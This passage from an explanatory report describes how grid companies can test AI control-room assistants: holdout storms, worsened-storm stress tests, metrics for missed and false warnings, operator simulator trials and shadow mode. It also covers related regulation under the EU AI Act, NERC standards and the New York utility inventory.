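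A grid company should test even more strictly than this study did. Essus and colleagues treated June 20 and June 22, 2019 as separate events, so a model tested on one had trained on the other, even though the same spell of weather may have caused both. When the company tests a model on a storm, it should not use any day of that storm, or the days around it, to train the model, set warning thresholds or adjust calibration. It should also test with the weather forecasts that were available at the time. The study used weather records reconstructed afterwards, so errors in real use would probably be larger.

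Language models pose another problem in tests based on past events, because their training data may include accounts of those events. The investigations of Winter Storm Elliott and the 2003 blackout are public, and a model trained on them could have memorized which line failed next. Testers can change the names, dates and network layout, or use events that happened after the model's training ended.

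### Making the storms worse

A replayed storm is new to the assistant but falls within the range of past conditions, which the next record-breaking storm will exceed. Essus and colleagues cite an earlier study of hurricanes in which outage models gave unrealistic results for wind speeds above those in their training data. A company can look for such failures by replaying a past storm with lower temperatures, a longer duration or more lines out of service.

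A power-flow solver can calculate whether a recommended switching action would have worked in the altered storm. A demand forecast is harder to check, because nobody knows how much electricity customers would use in cold they have never experienced. Testers can still check whether the assistant widens its forecast interval or gives a warning.

Testers can check whether the assistant warns soon enough by making a simulated storm worse in small steps. Suppose they lower the temperature by 1 °C at a time and add the line failures engineers would expect. If the assistant starts to recommend harmful actions at 4 °C below the record low but first warns at 7 °C below, operators could receive harmful recommendations without a warning between those temperatures. Lowering the warning threshold so that it warns earlier might close that gap, but the testers would then need to check the new threshold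 on a different storm.

The altered weather also has to be physically possible, because an assistant that recognises impossible weather as unfamiliar may not do the same for a real storm. For example, colder air holds less moisture, so testers can't lower the temperature and keep the same rain.

### Scoring answers and warnings

An assistant can reduce its errors by answering only easy questions. Testers should therefore report two figures together:

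share answered = recommendations given / all cases

error rate = wrong recommendations / recommendations given

Suppose assistant A gives recommendations in 180 of 200 test cases and 18 are wrong, an error rate of 10 percent. Assistant B gives recommendations in only 100 of those cases and 5 are wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. B's error rate is lower, but it left 100 cases to the operator, compared with A's 20. If only 2 of A's 100 most confident recommendations are wrong, A is the better choice when both are limited to 100 recommendations. Evaluators can't see this from a single accuracy figure for each assistant, so they need to compare error rates when the assistants answer the same proportion of cases, and repeat the comparison at several proportions.

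A *missed warning* is a wrong recommendation that the assistant gives without a warning. If the assistant warns about 12 of its 18 wrong recommendations, it misses 6, or a third. A *false warning* is a warning about a recommendation that was right. Testers should count false warnings per week of ordinary operation rather than calculate a percentage.

Testers should measure *lead time* from the warning to the deadline for a decision, not to the failure itself. The 2021 competition gave credit for alarms between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, but the right limits for a control room depend on the remedies available. Testers should report the shortest lead times as well as the average. Lead times of 58 minutes and 2 minutes average 30 minutes, but the 2-minute warning may be useless.

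### Operators in the simulator

The next step is to test what operators do with the advice. Each operator should face some emergencies alone and others with the assistant, in varying order, so that practice doesn't distort the results as it did in the ACAT trial. Some recommendations should be wrong but plausible, like the poor route that misled some of the airline pilots, and operators should not know how many will be wrong.

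*Appropriate reliance* combines h, the share of good advice accepted, with r, the share of bad advice rejected, both from the earlier cost comparison. Suppose 20 operators each face 10 emergencies with the assistant, which gives bad advice in three of them. If they accept 119 of the 140 good recommendations and reject 33 of the 60 bad ones, h is 85 percent and r is 55 percent. They respond correctly 76 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 70 percent they would score by accepting every recommendation.

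The most important comparison is with operators working alone. Testers could count how often operators restore the N-1 rule in time, and how much load they shed. The next table gives invented results for the first of these:

| | Operators alone | Operators with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies where the assistant's advice is good | 105 of 140 | 126 of 140 |
| Emergencies where the assistant's advice is bad | 45 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
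| Total | 150 of 200 | 156 of 200 |

Overall, the assistant seems to help a little, but that result depends on how much bad advice the testers chose to include. With these success rates, the assistant does more harm than good when over 37.5 percent of its advice is bad, as might happen in an ice storm. The company should therefore report the two kinds of emergency separately, then repeat the comparison with warnings switched on. A good warning would raise the 30 without lowering the 126 by much.

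The main obstacle is finding enough operators for a trial. TenneT had only eight GridOptions users, so several companies would probably have to run one together.

### Running with the advice hidden

In the last step, often called *shadow mode*, the assistant receives live data and records its recommendations and warnings, but operators don't see them. This tests the assistant on late measurements, failed sensors and half-updated network models, which developers tend to clean out of test data. Shadow mode also gives a realistic count of false warnings.

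In December 2022, ERCOT staff noticed the holiday error in their upgraded forecasting system only days before Winter Storm Elliott. If ERCOT had run the upgrade in shadow mode over Thanksgiving, it might have found the error a month earlier.

Shadow mode can't show how operators would respond to the advice. It also gives only partial evidence about whether the advice would have worked, because the operator's own action changes the grid. Engineers can save the grid's state at each recommendation and test the recommended action with a solver, but they can't know what would have happened afterward.

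The company also has to decide in advance when to break the secrecy. If the assistant detects that losing line A would overload line B, and a solver confirms it, an engineer should tell the operator, even though this spoils part of the test.

### How much a few storms can prove

Even a perfect record in these tests proves little if it includes only a few storms. Suppose the assistant missed no warnings in 20 independent storms. If its true chance of missing one is p per storm, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

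(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The assistant could therefore still miss a warning in up to 14 percent of storms. One miss in the 20 would raise that limit to about 22 percent. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would require 59 storms without a miss, and lowering it to 1 percent would require 299.

Few companies have records of that many storms. The data of Essus and colleagues cover 13 states over six years but include only eight days of winter storms. Even if those eight days were independent, an assistant with a perfect record on them could still have a true miss rate as high as 31 percent. Companies can share their records, but records from four grids hit by Winter Storm Elliott cover only one storm. A thousand altered versions of Elliott are useful for finding faults, but they don't count as a thousand storms.

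The 14 percent limit also applies only to storms like the 20 in the test. The calculation gives no limit for a storm worse than all of them. Counting storms can't prove that an assistant will warn in unprecedented conditions, so a company also needs safeguards that work if the assistant fails to warn, such as a power-flow check before each switching action.

### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded project that tests AI assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs until March 2027, and its partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's test protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and testers measure how well the system recovers. The protocol also covers operators' workload, trust and experience of using the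 tools. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned rounds of validation.

The protocol's 62 indicators cover much more than a competition score, but with so many, some may appear to improve by luck. If an assistant had no effect on any of them and each had a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck, about three would appear to improve. A company using the protocol should decide before the tests which few indicators the assistant must pass. For unfamiliar conditions, these should include missed warnings and the comparison with operators working alone.

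The project's software for grids, AINETUS, is free to use and modify. It includes recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, uncertainty estimates and a tool that predicts when a recommender will fail. The software grew out of two use cases, one of which involves alerting the operator when limited data prevent the assistant from working autonomously, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. This is close to deferring, although an assistant can have complete data and still be in conditions it has never seen.

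AINETUS is still at an early stage. LF Energy's *AINETUS* classes it as a "sandbox" project and lists voltage control and smarter alarms as future work. In a presentation also titled *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to release new versions in March and September. None of these accounts reports how operators performed with the assistant, so they don't yet show whether its warnings improve decisions.

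### What is known from deployment

Regulators are only beginning to find out which AI systems utilities use. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission named risks including invented answers, wrong settings and "functional brittleness", a tendency to fail when conditions change. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early.

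An inventory is a sensible start, because a regulator can't ask how an assistant behaves in a storm without knowing that the assistant exists. But a utility could list every system and describe careful procedures without testing any of the systems on a storm left out of the training data. The commission plans to judge the policies against common frameworks for governing AI, but it could learn more by also asking each utility how its assistant performed in the utility's five worst storms.

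An expert quoted by Wilden in October said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without records that show this, investigators may be unable to tell after a blackout whether the assistant gave bad advice, the operator misread good advice, or both relied on a faulty measurement.

For each recommendation, the company can save the inputs, the versions of the assistant and the network model, the stated confidence, any warning, and what the operator did. Engineers can then rerun the decision and use every storm after installation as another test. If the assistant is a language model, the company also needs to save the text it received and the result of each tool it used, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

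PJM held a summit on AI in grid operations on October 15, 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) wrote that possible uses include planning maintenance outages, improving forecasts and helping to train operators. He described one tool as already in use. It helps review applications to connect new power stations, which is far from live operations. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and wrote that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever".

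That is reassuring about who decides, but it leaves open what operators should see when the advice is unreliable. PJM's operators also had full discretion during Winter Storm Elliott, but they had only a vague warning about the forecast.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, including some used in supplying electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted in July moved the date for such systems to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Three of the Act's articles matter most here:

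- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's limits, including foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand those limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

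Many grid assistants may fall outside these rules. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the rules cover only systems that are a "safety component" and are used by an organisation officially designated as critical. Systems in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that installed an assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years.

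The definition of a safety component is open to interpretation. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. A developer could describe the same recommender as a way to prevent cascades or as a way to reduce redispatch costs. But describing it as a cost-saving tool may not exempt it, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

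The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle whether a control room assistant is high-risk. They classify a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but not demand forecasting. A system that warns the control room of coming outages is also not high-risk, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

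That reasoning leaves out missed warnings. An operator could trust a silent AI system just as FirstEnergy's operators trusted their silent alarms in 2003. The European Commission also reasons that such a system is only one of several precautions, which is a better argument but holds only if the other precautions don't depend on the same data.

### NERC's standards

In North America, NERC's mandatory standards leave authority with people. TOP-001 requires each company that operates part of the transmission grid to keep that part reliable by acting itself or instructing others. PER-003 requires certified operators in real-time positions. An assistant can recommend load shedding, but a company that follows its advice is still responsible for the result.

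Another NERC standard, TOP-010, comes closer to requiring a warning. It requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, the safeguard FirstEnergy lacked. It also requires companies to have a way to indicate the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments of the grid. If an assistant's predictions became part of those assessments, a company would have a good reason to show when the predictions were unreliable. But the standard might not cover an assistant that only suggests an action after the assessment.

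The AI Act and these standards do not specify whether an assistant should warn or defer in unfamiliar conditions, and they set no maximum rate of missed warnings or minimum lead time. Both require that the operator be able to reject a recommendation, but an operator can do that with or without a warning.

Grid companies can set such limits themselves when they buy an assistant. McCann FitzGerald notes that companies can use procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. The same documents could require tests on whole storms left out of the training data, set a maximum number of false warnings a week, and state how little time must be left for the assistant to stop deferring and show a prepared action instead.
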